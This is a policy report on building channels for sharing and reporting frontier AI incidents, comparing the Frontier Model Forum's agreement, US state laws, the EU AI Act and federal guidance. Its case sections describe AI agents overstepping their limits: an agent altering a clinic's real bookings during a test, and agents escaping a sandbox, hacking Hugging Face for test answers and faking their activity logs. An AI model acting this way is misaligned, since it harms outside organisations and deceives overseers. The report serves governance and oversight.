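# Building information channels to manage frontier AI risk: recommendations for developers, governments and others

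## What information channels for frontier AI are, and who has proposed rules for them

An information channel is a standing arrangement for passing safety-relevant information between organisations, with defined contents, senders and recipients. Developers and governments are now building such channels for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. US government documents of late 2026 call these systems "super intelligence". Channels range from loose arrangements, such as a company's security team occasionally briefing a government agency, to laws that require the company to notify a regulator within a fixed period.

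Information channels are needed because the company that builds a model is usually the first to learn that it has a dangerous capability, has a flaw in its safeguards, or has done something nobody asked for. The people who could limit the harm work elsewhere, for example at a rival company whose model has the same flaw, in a government biosecurity office, or at the organisation whose website the model has just tampered with. They can wait a long time to hear about the problem. An OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal of Australia's Medicare system on 18 June 2026, and the department heard of it by email on 10 September, as White reported in *Global AI cybersecurity concerns face new twist following Australia Medicare portal breach*.

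### Who knows what, and who needs it

Developers hold most of the facts about their own models, including the data and computing power that went into them, their results in internal tests, and what logs later recorded. But developers know little about each other. A company that discovers a new jailbreak, meaning a way to get a model to bypass its safeguards, cannot easily tell whether its competitors' models have the same weakness, or whether a competitor found the fix months ago.

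Governments have legal powers and specialists in weapons and cyber defence, but they often learn about AI developments late. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) gave the example of the European Union's AI Act, whose early drafts left out general-purpose models. In *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, Belfield (2025) discussed what a company could tell governments before it starts training a model, so that officials can prepare. The expected end date would let a government testing institute keep staff free, and the expected computing power and capability level would give officials two figures to check against each other. Reporting rules also need to specify which parts of government receive the information. Kolt and colleagues suggested that cybersecurity and biosecurity agencies might each receive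 the information in their own field. They wanted any agency receiving information to be able to keep it secret, understand it, act on it and stay impartial, but admitted that governments would have to build up much of this ability.

Outside evaluators are the companies, non-profits and public institutes that test models for dangerous abilities. They need access, time and some warning of when a model will be ready. They also find things that developers have not announced, so information about risks comes mainly, but not only, from developers. For example, according to *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026), the evaluator Transluce told the Canadian government in September 2026 that AI agents had apparently tried to hack the website of Canada's national library and archives in May and June.

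Affected third parties are the organisations and people affected by someone else's AI system. They may see from their own records that something odd happened, but can seldom tell whose system did it. They need to know which system acted, when it acted, what changed, and whom to contact.

Independent researchers bring expertise that companies and officials may lack, and they watch parts of the field that frontier developers cannot report on. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) point to a University of Toronto demonstration that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. When someone runs a downloaded model on their own hardware, its original developer may never see what it does. Matias and Zhang conclude that incident reporting has to be independent of the big developers.

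The public needs some technical detail, but less than any of these. Belfield mentions schools, universities and job-retraining services, which could plan for a more capable model if they knew it was coming. People outside the companies also need enough information to compare what a developer promised with what it did. The 2026 record on this is poor, even though several jurisdictions already had mandatory reporting rules. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, observes that the public learned of that year's incidents only through independent research and through disclosures by AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators.

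### Sharing, reporting and responding

Much of the current debate uses vocabulary from *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, published in May 2026. The Forum complains that people use the three terms in the title interchangeably.

Information sharing is the ongoing exchange of safety-relevant knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. It is usually voluntary, and participants both give and receive information. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a designated authority that a defined event has happened, usually required by a law or an agreement. Incident response is containing, repairing and recovering from an incident once someone has found it. The Frontier Model Forum compares the three roughly as follows.

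| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Ongoing | After an incident, within a set period | In real time, from the moment of discovery |
| Direction | Many-way | One-way, typically from company to authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Collective learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |
| Actors | Companies, researchers, governments | Regulators and oversight bodies | Internal teams and affected parties |

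The case for keeping sharing, reporting and response separate is about incentives. Sharing depends on trust, because companies will say less if they expect a penalty, a lawsuit or a lost advantage to follow. Reporting depends on a clear trigger. If the trigger is too wide, the authority receives many trivial notices and may miss a serious one. Response requires preparation, and a law that makes companies send notices does not by itself make anyone responsible for reading them. These arguments are plausible, but the Forum supports them only with reasoning and a general appeal to aviation and nuclear energy. It gives no data on how AI companies behave under different arrangements.

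Voluntary guidance from three US agencies divides the subject differently from the Forum. NIST (standards), NSA (signals intelligence) and CISA (civilian cybersecurity) issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* in October 2026. Its "Report" stage includes three practices, which are coordinating with affected parties, notifying government, and sharing information publicly. In the Forum's scheme, only notifying government counts as incident reporting. Coordinating with affected parties falls under response, and publishing what happened is closest to sharing.

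### One event, followed through

Suppose a developer is testing an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own with software tools, on a practice copy of a clinic's booking site. One night the agent changes forty appointments at the real clinic, and an engineer finds the changes in the logs the next morning.

The engineer immediately stops the agent and saves the logs, and a colleague telephones the clinic. A list of the forty bookings with their old and new times is actionable information, meaning that it is specific and timely enough for the recipient to act on the risk. The receptionist can use it to restore the schedule before patients turn up at the wrong hour. A vague warning that an AI system "may have interacted with" the clinic's website would give the clinic nothing to act on.

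Meanwhile the company's lawyers compare the event with the reporting threshold, the test for whether an event must be reported. The event looks like what the US agencies call a control incident, in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that violate limits its operator set. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a computer system or its information is the target of an ordinary cybersecurity incident. If an outsider had tricked the agent into changing the bookings, the event would fall outside the agencies' definition. Whether the company is legally required to report the event is a separate question, and the answer can differ from one law to another. If a law does require a report, the company sends its notice, and officials triage it, which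 means they first sort incoming reports by urgency and by who should handle them.

Some weeks later the engineers want to tell other developers and evaluators what went wrong, so that those teams can check their own tests for the same confusion between practice and live sites. This is information sharing, and it raises two worries. A full technical account might include a working attack method, which would make it an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information. A frank account would also be useful to a plaintiff. Hoefer notes that the same document can help engineers prevent the next failure and help a prosecutor establish what a company knew and when. The company may therefore ask for a safe harbour, a rule that limits the legal consequences of what a party reports or shares in good faith.

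Sharing can also happen sooner. If another developer had described a similar mix-up six months earlier, this developer might have caught the problem before the test began.

If the engineer had instead been watching, seen the wrong web address and stopped the agent before it saved anything, the clinic would have lost nothing. The event would have been a near miss, which creates a real risk of an incident but doesn't become one. The Forum thinks voluntary sharing generally suits near misses better than formal reports do, while GovAI wants mandatory reporting to cover them. A company could legally stay silent about its near misses under the Forum's approach but not under GovAI's, which would also give the authority many more notices to read.

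### Where the recommendations come from

Kolt and colleagues published an early full proposal in April 2024. Three of the ten authors worked at Google DeepMind or did the research there, and the others came mostly from universities and think tanks. Under the proposal, details of how a developer trains and deploys its models would go only to governments, because competitors could exploit them. Evidence of risks and harms, and descriptions of safeguards, would go to governments, independent experts and those developers that contributed information themselves. This reciprocity was meant to prevent free riding and give companies a reason to join.

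Kolt and colleagues acknowledged that companies might still refuse to take part because they feared leaking trade secrets, bad publicity, legal liability, or being the only one to admit problems. For a voluntary scheme, they suggested removing company names from what competitors see, though not from what governments see. They also suggested a kind of bond, which each developer would pay on joining and get back in stages as it took part in good faith. For a scheme with legal force, they suggested safe harbours, public money for the agencies that receive the reports, and sanctions for misreporting. They left open whether competitors should receive techniques for making a model behave as intended, since these are both safety measures and commercial assets. They also used "reporting" for all of these flows, including information about near misses, a blending of terms that the Forum later objected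 to.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made a political commitment by signing the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and China's Zhipu.ai. The signatories promised to be open with the public about how they manage severe risks, except where openness would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. They should still share what they withhold from the public "with trusted actors, including their respective home governments or appointed body, as appropriate".

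The commitment was a real step but a weak one, because it is voluntary and "as appropriate" leaves the judgement largely to the company. The only trusted actors the text names are the government of the country where a company has its headquarters and the bodies that government appoints. A foreign government whose website an agent disturbs has no clear claim under it. The signatories also promised only "to work toward" sharing information among themselves. Belfield's paper was an attempt to make the commitment more specific. For instance, a company could state publicly that its security protections meet its commitments and give the details only to its government.

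The Frontier Model Forum issued its brief on 12 May 2026 and presented the same material two days later at a workshop on AI incident management held by NIST, the US standards agency, which later counted more than 400 participants. The field's basic terms were still unsettled. Raunak and Cihon (2026) offered only working definitions in their opening slides, *AI Incident Management*, and their definition of misuse and malfunction required that the AI system had caused harm. By October NIST and its partner agencies had defined control incidents, which, as Hoefer notes, count whether or not they affect anyone outside the developer.

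The Forum wants channels with a precise scope, tied to specific impacts, that bring actionable information to the right people in time and improve safety knowledge beyond a single firm. Its recommendations come to seven:

- Design sharing institutions deliberately, settling the aim, who needs which information, and who governs the arrangement.
- Define reportable incidents precisely, with concrete thresholds or categories of harm and with input from those who must report.
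- Build the staff and procedures for responding to incidents in parallel with the duties to report them.
- Draw on the people, policies and practices that organisations already have for incidents outside AI.
- Keep participation in a sharing forum from triggering a duty to report.
- Set deadlines that leave time for thorough analysis.
- Do not treat a duty to report as a substitute for the ability to respond.

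Member firms fund the Frontier Model Forum, which wrote this list, and their representatives sit on the board that oversees it, according to the Forum's *Our mission* page. The brief names the members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which are among the companies that would have to file the reports. The Forum says that it does not lobby, and it told the workshop that it is "not involved in mandatory incident reporting". Still, narrower definitions, longer deadlines and a say in the wording would all make reporting easier for its members. The advice may still be good, since a regulator that receives too many trivial notices is less useful to everyone. But the list contains nothing on independent investigation, or on how anyone would discover that a company had failed to report. The Forum has some practical experience, having run a voluntary sharing agreement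 among its members since March 2025. It calls its recommendations "preliminary" and describes the whole field as nascent.

Starting in July 2026, a series of incidents became public in which AI agents had accessed the systems of outside organisations. In the first, the AI company Hugging Face detected and announced an intrusion a week before OpenAI said its system was responsible. These incidents tested the recommendations within months of their publication.

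Competing proposals soon followed. GovAI's brief, which Zaheed Kara wrote in September, proposed extending mandatory reporting to events during training, evaluation and internal use, and requiring independent investigations of the serious ones. In October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force declared that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it put a senior defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing the process, which did not yet exist. The three agencies' guidance, which came out a day after news of his appointment, sets out procedures, but they are voluntary. In November NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed incident information sharing and the division of responsibilities among organisations as future work.

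At a leaders' meeting on 28 October, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot scheme for reporting AI incidents, so that more than one company or country would learn from a serious failure, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). The Forum's seven recommendations do not address sharing information between countries.

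## Deciding what a voluntary sharing channel covers

No law specifies what a voluntary sharing channel must cover, so the organisations that set one up have to decide. The Frontier Model Forum advises them to keep the scope narrow. Under its approach, the founders first choose an objective, such as stopping people from using frontier models to cause mass harm, and then identify the kinds of information that would help, such as new jailbreaks. They choose recipients according to the kind of information, because the engineers who repair a model's safeguards are rarely the people who guard its servers. A sender who knows that safeguard engineers will read the message can include the prompts that worked, the safeguards they bypassed, and the model versions they worked on, so that the engineers can test the same prompts on their own model the same day.

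A channel for "AI safety concerns" would give the sender no such guidance, and the reader would have to work out what each message was for. The Forum expects participation in a channel like that to decline, which matters because nobody can make firms stay. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, recommended focusing on signal rather than volume to a House of Representatives subcommittee. Neither the testimony nor the Forum's brief compares narrow channels with broad ones, and the only evidence they offer is the Forum's account of its own first year.

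### Too much information and too little

The Forum thinks vague mandates lead to two opposite failures. One is over-sharing, where participants receive a stream of material without context, priorities, or clear relevance to their decisions. Google's feedback buttons suggest how a very wide channel can end up this way. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, tried to report jailbreaks with the buttons. They could mark a response as offensive or unsafe, but they had nowhere to describe the method that produced it. Whoever reads the results presumably has to find a dangerous technique among many ordinary complaints.

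Under-sharing occurs when information fails to reach the people who most need it because nobody has the job of receiving it. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a jailbreak that worked on a wide range of harmful requests, and included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper used the company's designated address for reports about its models and received only an automated reply.

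*Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) describes a larger gap of the same kind between companies and the US government. On 12 June 2026 the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 over what the company called a narrow jailbreak. According to Hersman, the two sides had no shared set of facts and improvised the rules. The dispute concerned cyber risk, where arrangements for sharing unclassified information are fairly well developed. For biological risk, Hersman finds no established mechanism between government and industry, and much of the relevant threat information is classified.

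These cases only partly support the Forum's position. The gap in biology arose because nobody had a mandate, not because a mandate was vague. A narrow channel can also cause under-sharing, because whatever its founders leave off the list has no recipient either.

### The Forum's agreement of March 2025

The Frontier Model Forum had already followed its own advice when it wrote it down. When its founders launched it in July 2023, they asked it to build secure ways to share safety information. According to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it then spent a year working with the member firms' experts and lawyers to define what the firms could share. It also held some early briefings. For instance, when Anthropic published several jailbreaks, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other firms. All six members signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025,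 and so far they have shared information only among themselves.

The agreement covers three categories of information, and only where the problem is unique to frontier AI:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that may undermine a model's safety, security or intended function. Jailbreaks belong here, and so does data poisoning, which means tampering with what a model learns from.
- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a frontier model or to manipulate it. Firms can share who the attackers may be, how they work and what technical traces they leave.
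- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm to society. The Forum's examples are help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyberattacks, and model autonomy.

By February 2026 the firms had exchanged these kinds of information, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*.

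The agreement also limits what a recipient may do with the information. The Forum lists nine permitted uses:

- detecting threats and profiling attackers
- making model development safer, for example by generating training data that closes a known safety gap
- preparing incident response plans in advance
- designing safety and security evaluations
- strengthening safeguards against known attacks
- safety research
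- writing internal safety policies and compliance procedures
- monitoring for odd behaviour, break-ins and misuse
- finding and fixing weaknesses in the recipient's own systems

Limits on use matter as much as limits on content because the same information can serve both safety and competition. Suppose one company tells another that its model became much better at virology after a certain kind of training. The second company could use this to write a test for its own model, but it could also copy the training method and sell a better product to drug companies. No rule about content can separate these uses, because a description detailed enough for the first is usually detailed enough for the second. A sender who fears being copied will leave out the details that make the message useful, so a credible limit on use should let firms share more.

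Adversarial distillation shows how hard the line is to draw. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model, and it becomes adversarial when someone does this on a large scale against the teacher's terms of service. Meserole treats it as a security threat, because the student acquires the teacher's abilities without its safeguards. It also costs the companies money. US officials put the loss to Silicon Valley laboratories at billions of dollars in annual profits, according to Roya News' *Rare alliance between major U.S. artificial intelligence companies*, and OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part in efforts to share information on the practice through the Forum. A firm that blocks a suspicious account on a rival's tip improves security and protects its revenue in one move. The permitted uses allow threat detection "solely for safety and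 security purposes", and it is not obvious how anyone would tell whether a firm had kept to that. The Forum's brief contains no account of who checks, or of what happens to a firm that breaks the rule. (Whether competitors may lawfully cooperate like this is a matter of antitrust law, which a later section takes up.)

Nearly all nine listed uses concern a company improving its own models, defences and plans. None plainly covers passing a warning to a government or to an outside organisation in danger. The full agreement may deal with this, but under the Forum's published description, a firm that learned of such a danger through the channel would have no clear permission to tell the organisation at risk.

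### Sorting five cases

How well the three categories work depends on what firms actually run into. Here are five cases, sorted by the Forum's published definitions.

| Case | Nearest category | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| A new jailbreak | Vulnerabilities | Good |
| An attempt to steal model weights | Threats | Good |
| A test result showing that a model helps with a biological weapon | Capabilities of concern | Good, but the firm may keep the details private |
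| A biased hiring tool | None | Outside the channel |
| An agent that acts outside its task during testing | Capabilities of concern or vulnerabilities | Poor |

Jailbreaks are the easiest to categorise, but the recipient can't tell from the category how serious one is. Some jailbreaks unlock one narrow answer and others defeat most of a model's safeguards. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that developers grade severity by their own unpublished and inconsistent standards, so a flaw that gets the top grade at one company might get a very low grade at another. Anthropic published an early draft of a common severity scale when it brought Fable 5 back in July 2026. According to Quartz (2026), the scale has four axes: how much capability an attacker gains, how broad the gain is, how easily someone could weaponise the jailbreak, and how easily others could discover it. In November the Forum proposed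 its own rating system, in the style of the CVSS scores that security teams use to rank software flaws (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*).

An attempt to steal model weights fits just as well. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model, so stealing them is a clear case of unauthorised access.

The biological test result belongs under capabilities of concern, but a firm may still not share it. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum published a scheme that sorts the results of biological safety tests into three tiers: those firms would publish, those they would disclose only within trusted expert networks, and those they would keep to themselves. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) summarises the scheme.

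The Forum deliberately excludes the hiring tool from the channel. It chose risks that are hard to handle through existing channels for AI in general, and even an ordinary model can discriminate when used in hiring. The exclusion is defensible so long as a company that discovers the bias can report it elsewhere, such as to an employment regulator.

The agent in the earlier example, which changed a clinic's real appointments during a test, is hard to classify. "Model autonomy" is on the list, but as a capability that could cause large-scale harm, and moving forty appointments is not large-scale harm. The engineers learned that the agent had confused two websites, but they learned little about the limits of its abilities. They might call the confusion a flaw in the model's "intended functionality" and file it under vulnerabilities, although the fault may lie in how they set up the test. The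 threats category does not fit because it covers attacks on models, and here the model did the damage.

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs described the same difficulty to Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*. When a model finds and uses access that it should not have had, Krell said, there is no patch to issue and no vulnerability identifier to publish. Krell expects the most valuable information to come from near misses, such as an agent that probes a boundary and fails, because nobody hears about those. The Forum itself holds that near misses generally belong in voluntary channels, and yet its own voluntary channel has no obvious place for this kind. (Laws have trouble with such events too. LawAI, a legal research group, found it far from clear whether the Hugging Face breach met the reporting thresholds in state law.)

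A channel's founders can only list the risks they have thought of. The six firms agreed on their categories more than a year before the agent incidents of summer 2026 became public. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page still listed the same three categories after the May 2026 brief, qualified by "at this stage". A simple fix would be to add a category for agent behaviour, or a catch-all category with one named person at each firm to sort the information submitted under it. A catch-all would bring back some of the vagueness the Forum warns about, but at least someone would be responsible for dealing with it.

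### The case against a narrow channel

The agreement covers a narrow range of information and has a narrow membership, but the arguments for restricting the information do not automatically justify restricting the membership. For example, a channel could carry only jailbreaks and still be open to a hundred developers.

To join the Forum, a firm must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. It also needs a track record of safety and a clear intention to contribute, according to the Forum's annual report. The resource requirement excludes small developers, civil society groups and most businesses that deploy someone else's model. No rule excludes open-weight developers, who publish their weights for anyone to download, but the smaller ones would not meet the resource requirement. Requiring a safety record is sensible if the worry is leaks,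 but it makes companies with poor safeguards the least likely to receive information about other firms' jailbreaks, even though they probably have the most to learn from it.

The Forum's defence is that its members are the organisations at the frontier and the ones most directly engaged in building fixes. That defence is harder to accept if severe risks also arise outside the frontier, as Matias and Zhang of the Citizens and Technology Lab argue they now do. They criticise New York's RAISE Act, which defines frontier models by the money and computing power spent on training them, because such a threshold cannot account for agents. They would judge risk by how autonomously a system acts, where it is deployed and what tools it can use. A modest model with access to a company's payment system could score high on these criteria and still fall below any computing threshold. Matias and Zhang report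 that by early 2026 people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of AI agent tools, and that half of the downloaded agents were designed to operate in unconstrained environments.

They also want incident reporting to cover the whole deployment supply chain, including downloaded models. They argue that reinforcement learning, a way of training models by rewarding results, gives models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that science has no reliable remedy for this. If they are right, a channel that carries only what developers find in their own tests will leave out any problems those tests fail to detect.

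Matias and Zhang are writing about mandatory reporting, but most of this applies equally to a voluntary channel with a membership test based on scale. They do not settle the problem of noise. Their remedies include common standards, which would make reports easier to compare, and infrastructure that reduces the burden of reporting, which would bring in more reports from an already enormous population of systems. Somebody would still have to decide which reports a given team should read.

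Some proposed channels are broader. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposed a voluntary national hub in the United States. ARI, the advocacy group behind the memo, explained that developers, deployers and other stakeholders could all report to it, covering both hazards likely to cause harm and harm already done. In August 2026 more than 120 technology organisations in an alliance led by the chipmaker Nvidia proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. Muncaster lists its draft principles, which include confidential reporting of security incidents and near misses, timely notice to affected organisations, and independent governance that no single vendor controls. SAFE would treat open and proprietary systems alike. It would cover the clinic and its agent, but probably not the hiring tool, because SAFE deals with security. Nvidia sells chips to open and closed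 developers, so an exchange that includes both suits its business. SAFE was still a draft, with an open call for others to help write it.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest something in between. Their clearinghouse would handle only flaws in models, but it would accept reports from any outside researcher who passed an identity check and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. They take the idea from the CERT Coordination Center, which has done this for software flaws since 1988. The proposal keeps the advantage of a narrow scope, which is that recipients get one kind of information and know what to do with it. It drops the restriction to six firms, for which the case is weaker, because a jailbreak built from simple, public techniques may well work on a small company's model too, and that company needs the fix as much as Google does. The main difficulty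 is trust, since each additional recipient could leak the information.

The Forum wants its channel to work alongside broader initiatives and whatever incident reporting systems emerge, and does not claim that it is enough on its own. That is reasonable if the other channels exist. But Meserole also advised Congress to strengthen existing channels rather than create entirely new ones, and there was little in place to strengthen for outside researchers or for biological risk.

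### How far the channel has widened

The Forum has said for some time that it wants more participants. In February 2026 it announced plans to pilot voluntary sharing with non-members, "starting with other frontier AI companies", and to build further channels with governments and others as needed. In May it said it was working to include other frontier companies and exploring what it could appropriately share with governments. Meserole told Congress in June that the Forum had six member firms, the same number as two years earlier.

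In September 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page listed new briefs on AI agents, biological tools and multilingual testing, but no new member and no pilot with outsiders. Its most recent entry about membership was from May 2024, when Amazon and Meta joined, and no later announcement is publicly known. A pilot could be running in confidence, as the channel itself does, and the Forum may have good reasons not to name a company that is trying out the channel. The plan was to begin with other frontier companies rather than small developers or civil society, who for now can use what the Forum publishes, including its briefs and the jailbreak rating system it proposed in November.

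## Deciding which incidents must be reported

Firms choose what to report through a voluntary channel, but a legal duty removes that choice for certain events. Lawmakers therefore have to define those events in advance, in words that a company's lawyers can apply within days of something going wrong. As of July 2025, there was no consensus on what counts as an AI incident, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025). Lawmakers and agencies have written definitions anyway, and these differ even on whether anyone has to have been hurt.

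### How a threshold works

A reporting threshold usually combines four tests:

- the type of event, such as a theft of model weights or an agent acting outside its task
- the kind and size of harm, such as one injury, fifty deaths or a billion dollars of damage
- whether the harm has to have happened, or whether a risk of it is enough
- the stage the model had reached, from training and testing to use inside the company and release

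The incident in which an agent moved forty appointments at a real clinic during a test would be reportable under a rule that covers any action outside an agent's task, but not under one that also requires a physical injury. If potential harm were enough, the company would have to judge whether a patient could have missed urgent treatment, and the engineer reading the logs may not know what the appointments were for. A rule that covered only released models would exclude the incident, because the agent was still in testing.

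When a rule requires an incident to meet several conditions at once, very few incidents may qualify, even if each condition sounds reasonable. Lawmakers also have to decide how sure a company must be that the event happened and that its model was responsible. In the first days after an incident, a company may have strong suspicions but few facts, so a rule that requires certainty may delay reporting.

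### Three states with one definition

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The text of the law, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds:

- Someone accesses, alters or copies out a frontier model's weights without permission, and death or bodily injury results.
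- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, and "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

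Under the weights category, a developer would not have to report the theft of a frontier model's weights until the theft led to an injury. By then, the state could do little about the theft itself.

California deliberately kept its categories narrow. A California Legislature analysis of the bill lists an amendment that limited some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". New York's 2025 bill required reports even where there was only a potential for serious harm, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. New York repealed that text before it took effect and replaced it with the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which repeats California's four categories almost word for word.

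Illinois uses them too. They appear in the engrossed text of SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the enacted definition of catastrophic risk "virtually identical" to the other two states' definitions. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

The states do differ on how sure a company has to be. California's duty runs from "discovering" the incident, while in New York and Illinois it is enough that the developer knows facts supporting a "reasonable belief" that one has occurred. (They also allow 72 hours where California allows 15 days.)

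None of the three laws limits reporting to released models, and the standard report must state whether the incident involved internal use. The exception for tests applies only to the deception category, and only when the test is meant to provoke deception.

### Europe and the federal agencies

The EU's AI Act also starts from harm, but sets the bar much lower. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), it defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of these:

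- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Serious injury to one person is enough to make an incident reportable under the Act. DLA Piper says the Act leaves many of the relevant terms vague or undefined, and that industry has complained about this.

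Under the EU AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, fills in some details. Under the code, a company must report when it reasonably suspects that its model caused the harm, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* notes that the code also makes serious cybersecurity breaches reportable. The Act's list does not mention them, which became important in the summer of 2026.

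The October 2026 guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA counts an event as a control incident if an agent took "significant uninstructed actions" against its operator's "explicit or implicit" limits. The incident can happen during development, evaluation or use. It need not involve hacking, since the agencies' examples include unauthorised payments and unauthorised messages to outsiders. A control near miss requires only "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of such an incident.

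The term "significant" is vague. Agents in testing often do small things nobody asked for, and two companies could disagree widely about which of these are significant. The agencies tell companies to create their own severity scores and list a common scoring system as future work.

| | State laws | EU AI Act and code | Federal guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of event | Weight theft, loss of control, catastrophe, deception of the developer | Any incident or malfunction; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Uninstructed agent actions that break the operator's limits |
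| Harm | Injury, death or catastrophic damage; none for deception | Serious harm to health, rights, property, environment or infrastructure | None needed |
| Is potential harm enough? | Only for deception | Not under the Act | Yes, as a near miss |
| Stage | Any, except tests meant to provoke deception | Disputed for models in testing | Development, evaluation or use |
| Binding? | Yes, in New York and Illinois from January 2027 | The Act is; the code is voluntary | No |

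### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI said the intruders were its own agents. It had been testing the offensive cyber skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model in an environment it meant to keep off the internet. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face to obtain the answers to the test, apparently without being told to by a human. About 700 agents took part, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

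This incident is a very good test of the state laws. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), written for LawAI, examines the definition the laws share. Three of its categories require actual harm on a scale that did not occur here. Only the deception category could apply, and an event must meet all of that category's conditions.

The agents had tried to pass OpenAI's test with stolen answers, which could be seen either as deceiving their developer or as using every means available to solve the task. In July, nobody outside the company knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. Clearer evidence of deception came in late August, when outside investigators reported that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs.

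The exception for tests probably does not apply. OpenAI had designed the evaluation to measure hacking skill on set tasks, and as far as Arnold and Llerena knew, it had not planned for an attack on a real company.

The requirement of "materially increased catastrophic risk" is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena point out that nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited, so the breach fell far short of fifty casualties or a billion dollars in damage. Better cyber skills raise the possible damage, but so do most improvements in a model. On the other hand, the breach was a real unsupervised cyberattack, which is one of the behaviours the definition names. The statute doesn't explain how a company would measure the increase in risk.

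California officials concluded that the breach was not reportable. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold". The finding about the logs was not yet public, but the office's spokesperson later defended the law's scope, telling Mission Local that SB 53 does not aim to collect a report on every cyber incident at an AI company.

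That is a fair description of the law, and the aim is defensible, since few people would want AI companies to report every phishing email they receive. But the breach was also the first known cyberattack that unreleased AI systems had carried out on their own, which is close to what the legislature said it wanted to hear about. It wrote in SB 53's findings that timely reporting lets the government respond if dangerous capabilities emerge.

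Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee that held the hearing, said it was "no secret" that no frontier company had met the thresholds when the law passed. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, but has since called for strengthening SB 53.

Arnold and Llerena raise a more general objection, which seems right. It often takes an investigation to establish whether a model deceived anyone or whether an event points to catastrophic risk. The report is supposed to prompt that investigation, but the law makes reporting depend on its findings. The faked logs came to light only because OpenAI chose to give outsiders access.

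### Why lawyers disagree about the EU duty

OpenAI reported the breach to the EU AI Office. The office judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by late November the Commission was questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Whether the Act required OpenAI to report the breach is still in dispute.

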